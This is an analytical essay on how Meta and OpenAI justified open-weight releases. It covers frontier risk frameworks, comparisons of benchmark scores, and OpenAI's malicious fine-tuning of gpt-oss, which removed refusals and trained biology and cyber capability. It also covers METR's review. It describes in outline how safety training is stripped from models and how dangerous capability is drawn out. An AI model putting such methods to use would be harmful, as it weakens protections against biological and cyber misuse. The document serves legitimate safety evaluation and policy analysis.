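In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which set conditions for future releases. Its thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of a set of threat scenarios that could lead to catastrophe, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little training. IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* reported that a model counted as critical risk if it would uniquely enable a scenario. It counted as high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario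 but did not enable it. Meta promised to withhold a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a critical-risk model if it could not mitigate the danger.

The word "uniquely" makes the definition of critical risk depend on a comparison. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* pointed out that it was unclear how a model would be classified if another model, or a small group of human experts, could also make the scenario possible. If the model was not classed as critical for that reason, then, read literally, the definitions would not class it as high risk either, because high risk applied only to models that fell short of enabling an attack. Meta may well have intended to treat such a model as high risk, but the definitions do not require that.

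The Center for AI Policy also criticized a rule that a model crossed a threshold only if it had every capability a threat required. Under this rule, a model could solve the one step at which attackers usually fail and still stay below the threshold. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* found the cyber thresholds very high and the planned mitigations unpromising.

Meta replied in general terms that openness improves safety. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* quotes Meta's statement that open sourcing AI "is not optional; it is essential", partly because organizations can learn from one another's assessments. This is a reason to publish evaluations, and outsiders can study a model more easily when they have its weights. However, these benefits do not establish which comparison should decide a release.

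Meta later changed much of the wording that the critics had attacked. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, treats a model as high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, which a model can do even if others do too. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in only one of the two ways a model can be classified as critical risk.

The second version also uses a more stable baseline to decide which catastrophes count. An outcome must be "net new", meaning that people without general-purpose AI could not bring it about at that scale or cost with existing tools. A competitor's open release therefore cannot stop an outcome from counting as net new. Meta still tests comparable models, but mainly to anticipate risks and put its own results in context.

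Meta now also accepts the objection about modified copies for open-weight releases. It says it will consider attackers who can train a model further, and that before publishing weights it will train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities. In cybersecurity, the first test is a set of simple hacking exercises. Meta rates a model moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each. For an open release, the model must also stay below 75% after fine-tuning. A model that reaches 75% in any category moves on to more realistic tests, and Meta treats it as high risk until they are finished.

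Meta will deploy a high-risk model only if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In Meta's biological example, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under each of a set of typical attacks. Such refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. If Meta applies its rule about attackers who fine-tune, it has almost no way to publish the weights of a model that is high risk before mitigation.

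### From web search to other open models

Meta published less evidence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, than for Llama 3. The model card mentions expert-designed evaluations of chemical and biological risk but gives no scores for them. On cyber risk, it states that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. The card describes no study with a control group, so an outsider could not repeat the power calculation above.

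Later in 2025 Meta used a different comparison for Code World Model, a smaller open-weight model for programming. In tests, Meta found it weaker than other open-weight models in the areas of concern and concluded that publishing the weights was safe. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. However, if one expert fine-tunes the model and publishes the altered copy, attackers without that expertise can download it.

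Crude tests may be good enough for such a comparison if the gap is wide and the better model is a real substitute. But the result does not show whether the better model was safe to publish.

Meta then stopped publishing the weights of its leading model for a time. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, though Zuckerberg said that open models would follow. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the release a clean break from the Llama family. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Because that finding applies to a hosted product, it does not support publishing the weights.

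Meta wrote in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) that it could not rule out that the next version, when tested without mitigations, reached the high-risk threshold in both cybersecurity and the chemical and biological domain. It released the model anyway, arguing that several layers of mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, so it relied on safeguards instead, as OpenAI had with ChatGPT agent a year earlier.

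In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that it was trained using the larger model's outputs. Compressed versions fit on a single consumer graphics card. The safety argument appears in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models. Meta held that Glimmer fell outside its framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but assessed it anyway as a precaution and rated it moderate risk or lower in every domain.

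Meta gave Glimmer the same cyber rating as Muse Spark 1.0 without measuring it, because Glimmer is broadly weaker. That inference is reasonable for two models deployed in the same way. But under Meta's framework the rating depends on how people will be able to use the model, and an open release calls for tests after fine-tuning that a hosted one does not. The card reports no test after hostile fine-tuning.

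For chemical and biological risk, Meta compared Glimmer with open models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, and with the much larger Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot:

| Test (percent correct) | Muse Glimmer | Google's Gemma4-31B | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
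| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Meta found Glimmer about as capable as models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, and concluded that it was unlikely to materially enable new threats. Separate tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers also resulted in a rating of moderate or lower.

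The scores mostly support the comparison. On ProtocolQA, though, Glimmer beats both models of its size and comes within two points of Kimi K3. Someone who has one graphics card and cannot run Kimi K3 therefore gets better performance on that test from Glimmer than from the other two models. The table also doesn't include human experts, so a reader cannot tell from it whether all four models are harmless or all four are already dangerous.

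### Publishing Muse Spark

Zuckerberg defended the return to open weights in a long essay published with Glimmer. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, he argued that a small number of companies or institutions should not control superintelligence, and that a balance of power favouring people is the foundation for addressing safety risks. He also warned that if the US fell behind, its national security could suffer greater and longer-lasting damage than any single risk of AI development would cause. This argument goes beyond comparing one model with another and compares a world with open American models to a world without them. That makes it much harder to test, because no model evaluation can measure a balance of power.

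The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models. It cited two sources who said the US government had told developers it would not run its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models. The directors' approval would matter more without those tests, although approving criteria is a weaker check than testing whether a given model meets them.

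On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end desktop computers. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the release thresholds of Meta's "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It refers readers to a model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report.

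Three months earlier, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk without mitigations. Meta may have found the open model less capable in the dangerous domains, judged the new safety training hard to remove, or changed its conditions for release. Each would be a different safety argument, and the announcement does not make clear which one applies. The only protection the announcement describes is additional safety training, and safety training was the protection that others removed most cheaply from Llama 2 and Llama 3.

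Meta could also have argued that stronger open models already existed. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* notes that Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, all from Chinese developers, scored higher than Muse Spark Open on a test of coding tasks in a terminal. This result shows that attackers have capable alternatives, but because it comes from one benchmark of ordinary programming, it does not show that those models are equally useful for an attack.

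TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

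## gpt-oss: testing a model after hostile fine-tuning

Critics of the Llama 3 studies objected that Meta had tested the model as released, although attackers could download and alter it. OpenAI designed its safety argument for gpt-oss to answer that objection. Before publishing the weights, it trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured how dangerous it had become.

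On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b (117 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b (21 billion). The larger model fits on a single data-center graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) begins with the usual test. As released, gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in AI self-improvement. Because attackers could change the model, OpenAI asked two more questions:

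1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
2. Would releasing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

OpenAI answered no to both. The question about High capability concerns absolute risk, and the question about other open models concerns marginal risk.

OpenAI could not assume that gpt-oss lacked High capability, because less than three weeks earlier it had stopped claiming that ChatGPT agent lacked it. It needed evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than ChatGPT agent.

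Most of that evidence comes from the study by Wallace and colleagues, which OpenAI published on the day of the release. They call their method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They applied it only to the larger, more capable model, using a version from shortly before the end of training. The model card gives scores for the final version, so its scores differ slightly from the study's.

### The attacker OpenAI imitated

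A fine-tuning test has to assume something about who does the fine-tuning, because people with more money and skill can improve a model further. Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who:

- understands machine learning and has good software and hardware for training models;
- can collect specialist data in the harmful field;
- can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing;
- cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

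It makes sense to leave out attackers who could train such a model from scratch, since they would gain little from the release. But budget alone does not distinguish them from the assumed attacker. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the assumed attacker's budget. A developer also pays for much more than the final training run, including failed experiments, data and staff. Still, the assumed attacker probably lacks expertise more than computing power.

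OpenAI had some advantages over this attacker. It used the internal system it uses to train its own reasoning models, and it had biology data that a novice could not have put together. Wallace and colleagues say this helps to estimate the upper bound of what a novice could get from the model. That bound is relevant because OpenAI defines High capability in biology in terms of novices, who could download a copy that someone more skilled had trained.

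OpenAI did not try to maximize self-improvement, the third field it tracks. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was clearly below High in this field. It had also practiced many software engineering and research tasks during its ordinary training, so they thought a little more training was unlikely to change the result.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

OpenAI's researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

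OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version to search the web while reasoning, because browsing had substantially improved earlier models' results on biological risk tests. The training data included public sets of biology and chemistry questions, OpenAI's own specialist data, and the browsing tasks used for Deep Research, its web research tool.

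In early experiments, gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts in finding errors in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. The researchers therefore made extra training material by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors.

The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program or solves a related puzzle to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges were at high-school or university level, or had no assigned level. The model could use a command line, common security tools and a web browser, but the researchers blocked websites that carried solutions and any page containing the right flag. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

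Wallace and colleagues expected this training to bring targeted improvements, not a large general improvement, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. They published only an outline of their methods and kept the tuned models' weights private.

### Biology: strong on questions, weaker on failed experiments

Four tests provide most of the biology results:

- Gryphon Free Response consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. OpenAI wrote it with the biosecurity specialists Gryphon Scientific.
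- Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things that people usually learn only by working in the field or by trying a procedure themselves.
- ProtocolQA has 108 questions about published protocols into which someone has introduced a serious error. The model reads what went wrong in the laboratory and explains how to fix the procedure.
- TroubleshootingBench is similar, but uses 52 protocols that scientists with doctorates had carried out themselves and that are not available online.

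The table compares the tuned model with people, o3, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. An 80th-percentile expert scores better than about 80% of the experts tested. A consensus score counts only the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Human expert scores | Tuned gpt-oss and the experts | Tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Tuned gpt-oss and open models |
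|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20% | above | below | within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two | 1 point above | comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | below both | below | slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below | significantly above all three |

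The released model scored 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After tuning, it passed the expert score.

The tuned model was much better at answering written questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. This supports OpenAI's conclusion, because written information is easier to find elsewhere than help with a failed experiment. OpenAI adds that a text-only model is less useful in a laboratory, where people often need help with something they can see.

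However, every model OpenAI tested scored above the human average of 40% on a further set of virology troubleshooting questions. The finding that gpt-oss falls short of experts at troubleshooting therefore depends on the two protocol tests.

The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is too small to mean much, since some of the study's results are uncertain by several points. OpenAI found that o3 scored slightly higher than the final version of gpt-oss on that test too. Asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not improve its scores on Tacit Knowledge or troubleshooting.

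As an outside check, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of new biotechnology, ran four automated tests together with OpenAI. The tests covered work with dangerous pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few leading specialists could answer. On average, the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

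These results are less reassuring than OpenAI's own, in which the tuned model mostly scored below o3. SecureBio also set longer tasks, including biological design, and had people test the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found overall that the tuned model was generally better than DeepSeek but less reliable and less thorough than o3.

### Cybersecurity: little gain from training

On the professional challenges, the tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the untuned gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

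OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to combine several steps into a complete attack. In one, the model had to break into an online shop and move between several machines. Every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints, but Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes.

When every model scores zero on a test, the result shows that all of them lacked something needed to pass, but not which one is more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, but they expect that a security professional could solve every range and most of the challenges. They consider a poor result strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, but they do not treat a good result as proof of High capability.

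The training probably helped so little because the changes that improved the biology results did little for cybersecurity. The untuned gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Browsing also added little, since even after training the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with cybersecurity. An attacker might therefore gain little by training it on more hacking exercises. But a later model that was better at long tasks could be more dangerous even without hostile training.

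The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best one. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also just try again. To estimate how much this helps, Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to the formula

*success within k attempts = 100% × [1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)]*

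where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α describes how much a new attempt differs from the earlier ones. If α is 1, every attempt is independent, like a new roll of a die. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose that p is 20%. With α at 1, the model needs 7 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success. With α at 0.5, it needs 39.

The tuned gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. OpenAI's usual score counts success within 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think that needing so many attempts would probably deter someone attacking a live system in secret, because each failure could give them away. They accept that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. Open weights make this easier, because no host can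 see the failed attempts or limit their number.

### The argument from o3

OpenAI did not write its argument out in numbered steps, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b is on average no more capable than o3 on tests of biology and cybersecurity.
2. OpenAI has judged o3 to be below High capability in both fields.
3. A model that does no better than o3 on these tests is no closer to High capability than o3.
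4. Therefore the tuned gpt-oss-120b is below High capability.
5. An attacker of the assumed kind could not make the model much more capable than OpenAI did.
6. Therefore no such attacker could raise it to High capability.
7. If attackers cannot raise a model to High capability, its developer may publish the weights even though most safeguards will stop working.
8. Therefore the release is acceptable.

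The tests support the claim that the tuned model is no more capable than o3, although the two scored about the same on SecureBio's automated tests. How reassuring this is depends on how far o3 is below the threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High, so a model of similar capability would be too. The margin is smaller in biology, where METR (2025) described o3 as close to the threshold.

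Two results that don't depend on the comparison with o3 also support the conclusion that the tuned model is below High. The model fell short of human experts on both protocol tests, and it failed every cyber range when given no hints.

Two models with equal test scores could still differ in how useful they are (premise 3). Some differences make gpt-oss look safer. In OpenAI's tests without browsing, it gave wrong answers to 49% of questions about people, compared with 36% for o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3. A novice who cannot recognize a false instruction would find such a model harder to rely on. But OpenAI notes that browsing tends to reduce these errors, and an attacker can connect gpt-oss to the web.

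The claim that attackers could not do much better than OpenAI (premise 5) depends on how thorough OpenAI's attempt was. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their attempt may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools.

Premise 7, that a model below High may be published, is a rule OpenAI chose, and no test could confirm it. OpenAI's framework uses the same threshold for hosted and open models, although OpenAI can correct a misjudgment only for a hosted one. Someone could therefore accept every test result and still want a larger safety margin before an open release, as the framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI calls for.

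The argument also covers only severe harm in two fields. It gives no reason to think gpt-oss is useless for fraud or harassment. For such harms, OpenAI tested how often the released model refuses, but anyone with the weights can undo those refusals.

### The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen

Because OpenAI could not intervene after the release, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to what the model would add to existing technology. They compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology, where OpenAI found it most capable. In cybersecurity they used o3 as the only baseline. The argument for biology has these steps:

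1. Attackers can already download DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.
2. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scores at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.
3. Models with similar scores give attackers similar help.
4. Therefore releasing gpt-oss-120b adds little to what attackers can do in biology.
5. It is acceptable to release a model that adds little and that attackers cannot raise to High capability.
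6. Therefore the release is acceptable.

The claim about similar scores (premise 2) has a stronger and a weaker form. OpenAI makes the stronger claim in the model card's introduction, writing that on most tests at least one unmodified rival comes close to matching the tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues describe the tuned model as generally the most capable of the group. They make the weaker claim that on most tests another open model already scores at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing, but an attacker could tune the model and give it a browser.

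The clearest exception is TroubleshootingBench, where both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals. This matters because the test covers practical laboratory problems whose solutions are not online. Wallace and colleagues therefore conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They did not fine-tune the rivals, so their comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead.

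OpenAI found that no single open model consistently outperformed the others on biology tests, so an attacker without gpt-oss might need more than one model to get equally good help with every part of a project. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are also several times larger than gpt-oss-120b, so comparing scores may understate how much the release added for someone with limited equipment.

The comparison also depended on which models other companies released while OpenAI was testing. At first, OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its baseline, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with the tuned gpt-oss. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so this finding comes from OpenAI alone.

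OpenAI was right to update the baseline, since attackers had access to the new models. But the update made the release look less significant without making gpt-oss less capable. A series of small steps can raise the total risk in this way. OpenAI gave no figure for how large an advance would have been "significant", so it is unclear whether a lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek would have counted.

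The comparison also depends on the conclusion of the argument from o3, that attackers cannot raise the model to High. Without it, comparing the model with its three rivals would show only that other developers had already released models of similar strength, not that those releases were safe.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the fine-tuning tests. According to OpenAI, the group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after training with some of the best methods available. The model card reports no judgment by the group about whether the benefits of the release outweighed the remaining risk.

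Wallace and colleagues did not make that judgment either. They write that their study "does not aim to make a final determination" of the risk from the release. That determination also depends on how attackers might behave and which safeguards are available. In their 2025 abstract, they say that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In their abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they instead say the results led them to believe that the net new harm was "limited".

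OpenAI gave outside reviewers the even narrower task of commenting on the fine-tuning method. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR states that it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights.

In the model card, OpenAI writes that open models may be especially valuable in global health, where privacy and cost can limit the use of hosted ones, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations. But OpenAI does not weigh these benefits against the small increase in biological capability. The published case for the release therefore consists of two findings about capability and OpenAI's rule that a model below High does not need the safeguards required at that level.

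Wallace and colleagues do not expect those findings to hold for long. They write that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They suggest that developers would then need ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks, and that society would need to invest more in protection against biological and cyber threats.

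## What a fine-tuning test can and cannot exclude

A fine-tuning test gives the highest score that one team reached with the methods and time it had, but a decision to publish weights depends on the highest score anyone could reach, now or later. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is good evidence about that maximum only if its researchers came close to it, the scores track real harm, the comparison model o3 is below OpenAI's High capability threshold, and later tools will not raise the maximum much.

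These conditions interact. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single score captured how dangerous a model is. Let *T* be the score at which a model becomes High, *o* the score of o3 and *g* the score of the tuned gpt-oss. Let *s* be the shortfall, meaning the points that a better attacker could still add to *g*. The ceiling, *g + s*, is below *T* only if

*s < (T − o) + (o − g)*

For gpt-oss to stay below High, the shortfall must be smaller than gpt-oss's distance from o3 plus o3's distance from the threshold. If, hypothetically, gpt-oss scored 52, o3 scored 55 and the threshold were 60, an attacker would have to add 8 points to reach High. If the threshold were 56, 4 points would be enough. OpenAI published gpt-oss's distance from o3 but not o3's distance from the threshold, and nobody can measure the shortfall directly.

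David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, raised a more general objection in February 2026, when he told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Strictly, that is true of any finite set of tests, including crash tests for cars, but engineers still rely on such tests when the margin is wide. OpenAI's margin was wide in cybersecurity and much narrower in biology.

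### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR to review its fine-tuning method before the release. OpenAI allowed METR to recommend additional evaluations or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, but each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

The reviewers received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts of a model's answers. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tried out the method. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of the reviewers' advice. METR therefore commented early enough to improve the test, but its recommendations were not an assessment of the gpt-oss results.

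METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It later compared them with the published study:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | none made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

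OpenAI counted nine recommendations as addressed. METR does not explain why its count differs, but it describes the sixth urgent recommendation as partially addressed, and including that one would give nine. In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI also listed the outside recommendations it had and had not implemented.

Some of the changes affected results that the safety argument relies on. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols, had overestimated how well models performed. METR asked for further checks of the test, and OpenAI corrected the problems and reran all the models. METR also wanted training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the error-finding exercises it had made with o3. Without that training, a model might have scored poorly just because it hadn't been taught the task.

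The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR writes that this did not change its conclusions. METR did remove one passage at OpenAI's request, because OpenAI considers the contents of unpublished drafts confidential. The passage described differences between the draft and the published study relevant to OpenAI's criteria for High capability, the subject METR was least satisfied with.

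### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for High. It first described a holistic process and later cited "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose or explain the thresholds or say how it had registered them.

Pre-registration means writing down a criterion before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. Private pre-registration can help a company avoid fooling itself, but an outsider still cannot tell whether the criterion was sensible or whether the company kept to it.

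OpenAI's two answers are compatible, because its Preparedness Framework treats test results as indications and leaves the final decision to overall judgment. But this means a model could cross a registered threshold without being classed as High. To judge the gpt-oss decision, a reader would need to know both the threshold and what evidence could override it.

A developer might reasonably decline to publish such thresholds because they could reveal which biological skills matter most to an attacker, or because other companies could train their models to score just below them. METR mentions no such reason in its account, and neither concern would have prevented OpenAI from showing the thresholds to METR, which was already bound by a nondisclosure agreement.

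METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models, but it accepts that this is difficult when new tests replace old ones. As a compromise, it suggests developers could update the thresholds regularly, provided they share each update with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use it.

The missing threshold matters most in biology, where a fairly small shortfall in OpenAI's fine-tuning could have changed the result. Tse and colleagues argue that risk estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should reflect this uncertainty when they report and use the estimates. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss had not reached High but did not give a margin.

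### How close OpenAI came to the ceiling

Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study for OpenAI, acknowledge that they may not have brought out everything the model could do. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. The cybersecurity set had many cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days (vulnerabilities still unknown to the software's maker).

The model also worked with simple tools, a browser or a command line. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did better in a hierarchical system that tracked the work and delegated parts of it to other agents. An attacker could also add specialist hacking software or combine gpt-oss with other models.

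This limitation especially matters for the cybersecurity result, because better software around the model might fix some of its problems with time management and tools without changing its weights. OpenAI had more room for error in cybersecurity than in biology, but it also left more obvious improvements untried there.

In biology, the main untested possibility is that further pretraining on the data OpenAI removed might have made the model more capable. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the removed documents afterwards. They relied on reinforcement learning, although they note that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning.

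Wallace and colleagues infer from indirect evidence that attackers may get no quick gains from extra biology data. OpenAI did not reduce the biology data for o4-mini as it did for gpt-oss, yet after training to remove its refusals, o4-mini did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the documents missing from gpt-oss's training data. Returning those documents to a copy of gpt-oss and measuring the change would have tested the inference directly.

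Casper and colleagues list several ways attackers can alter a model besides fine-tuning, including pruning (removing parts of the model), merging its weights with another model's, and distillation. Some of these mainly weaken safeguards, which adds little once the model almost never refuses requests. Merging and distillation could also give the model new skills. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have studied fine-tuning far more than the other methods, and that it is still unclear which modifications a worst-case test should include.

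A fine-tuning test cannot try every possible attack. Even ordinary fine-tuning attacks vary in their data, training algorithm, number of steps and learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. With five options for each, testing every combination would take 625 training runs. Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet has a general understanding of which combinations are necessary and which are redundant.

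OpenAI's additional methods brought little or no gain in either field. This is evidence that it was near the limit of what the methods it tried could achieve, and it makes a large hidden ability less likely. But one company ran all these experiments in a limited time, so a weakness in its data or tools could have affected all of them.

### What the scores measure

Even a perfectly tuned model can get a misleading score if the test measures danger poorly. A model could fail a question about a harmless protocol and still help someone with a dangerous one. It could also answer the question correctly but be of little use to a person with no laboratory.

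The comparison with human experts is also imprecise. The expert score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench comes from only 12 scientists, so adding or removing one unusually strong expert could shift it. If the test's 52 questions are a random sample of similar problems, a score near 36% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The test can distinguish a novice from a specialist, but it cannot reliably show whether a model is slightly worse or slightly better than the experts.

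In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tested whether the model could work largely by itself. They expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate and expand their operations, not from people who use it as a coding assistant. This fits OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity. But the tests did not measure what the model could do with an experienced attacker who could step in when it wasted time or abandoned a good lead.

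### The rivals' own worst case

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open-weight models it was compared with, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. Suppose the tuned gpt-oss scores 55 and an untuned rival scores 51. If the same training would raise the rival to 57, gpt-oss would trail by 2 points instead of leading by 4.

The bias therefore makes OpenAI's claim of low marginal risk more credible. It also means the study cannot show how dangerous the existing open models were. If one of them could have reached High after fine-tuning, OpenAI could truthfully have said that gpt-oss added little risk, but only because a dangerous model was already public.

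OpenAI made one attempt to narrow this gap. It tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much web browsing and related training might improve an open model. The test gives a useful indication, but Perplexity built the tool for ordinary research questions, and nobody had trained it to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology.

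### A company that retrains the model and republishes it

METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the study assumed an attacker would have. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to develop further.

The start-up doesn't have to intend any harm. Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for ordinary science or cybersecurity can also produce dangerous capabilities. A company with large private data sets and its own biologists could increase those capabilities more than OpenAI did in its test, while trying only to build a better laboratory assistant.

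OpenAI left out the most capable attackers because they would gain little from gpt-oss. That reason does not cover a company that republishes its work, because the people who gain are those who download the result. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who run models with published tools and tricks but do not change the weights;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine;
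- professional teams, which can retrain a model fully and build systems around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, private data, money and computing power are comparable to those of a developer.

They stress that the interaction between tiers matters most, because ordinary users can run whatever a well-resourced actor publishes. They therefore want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do.

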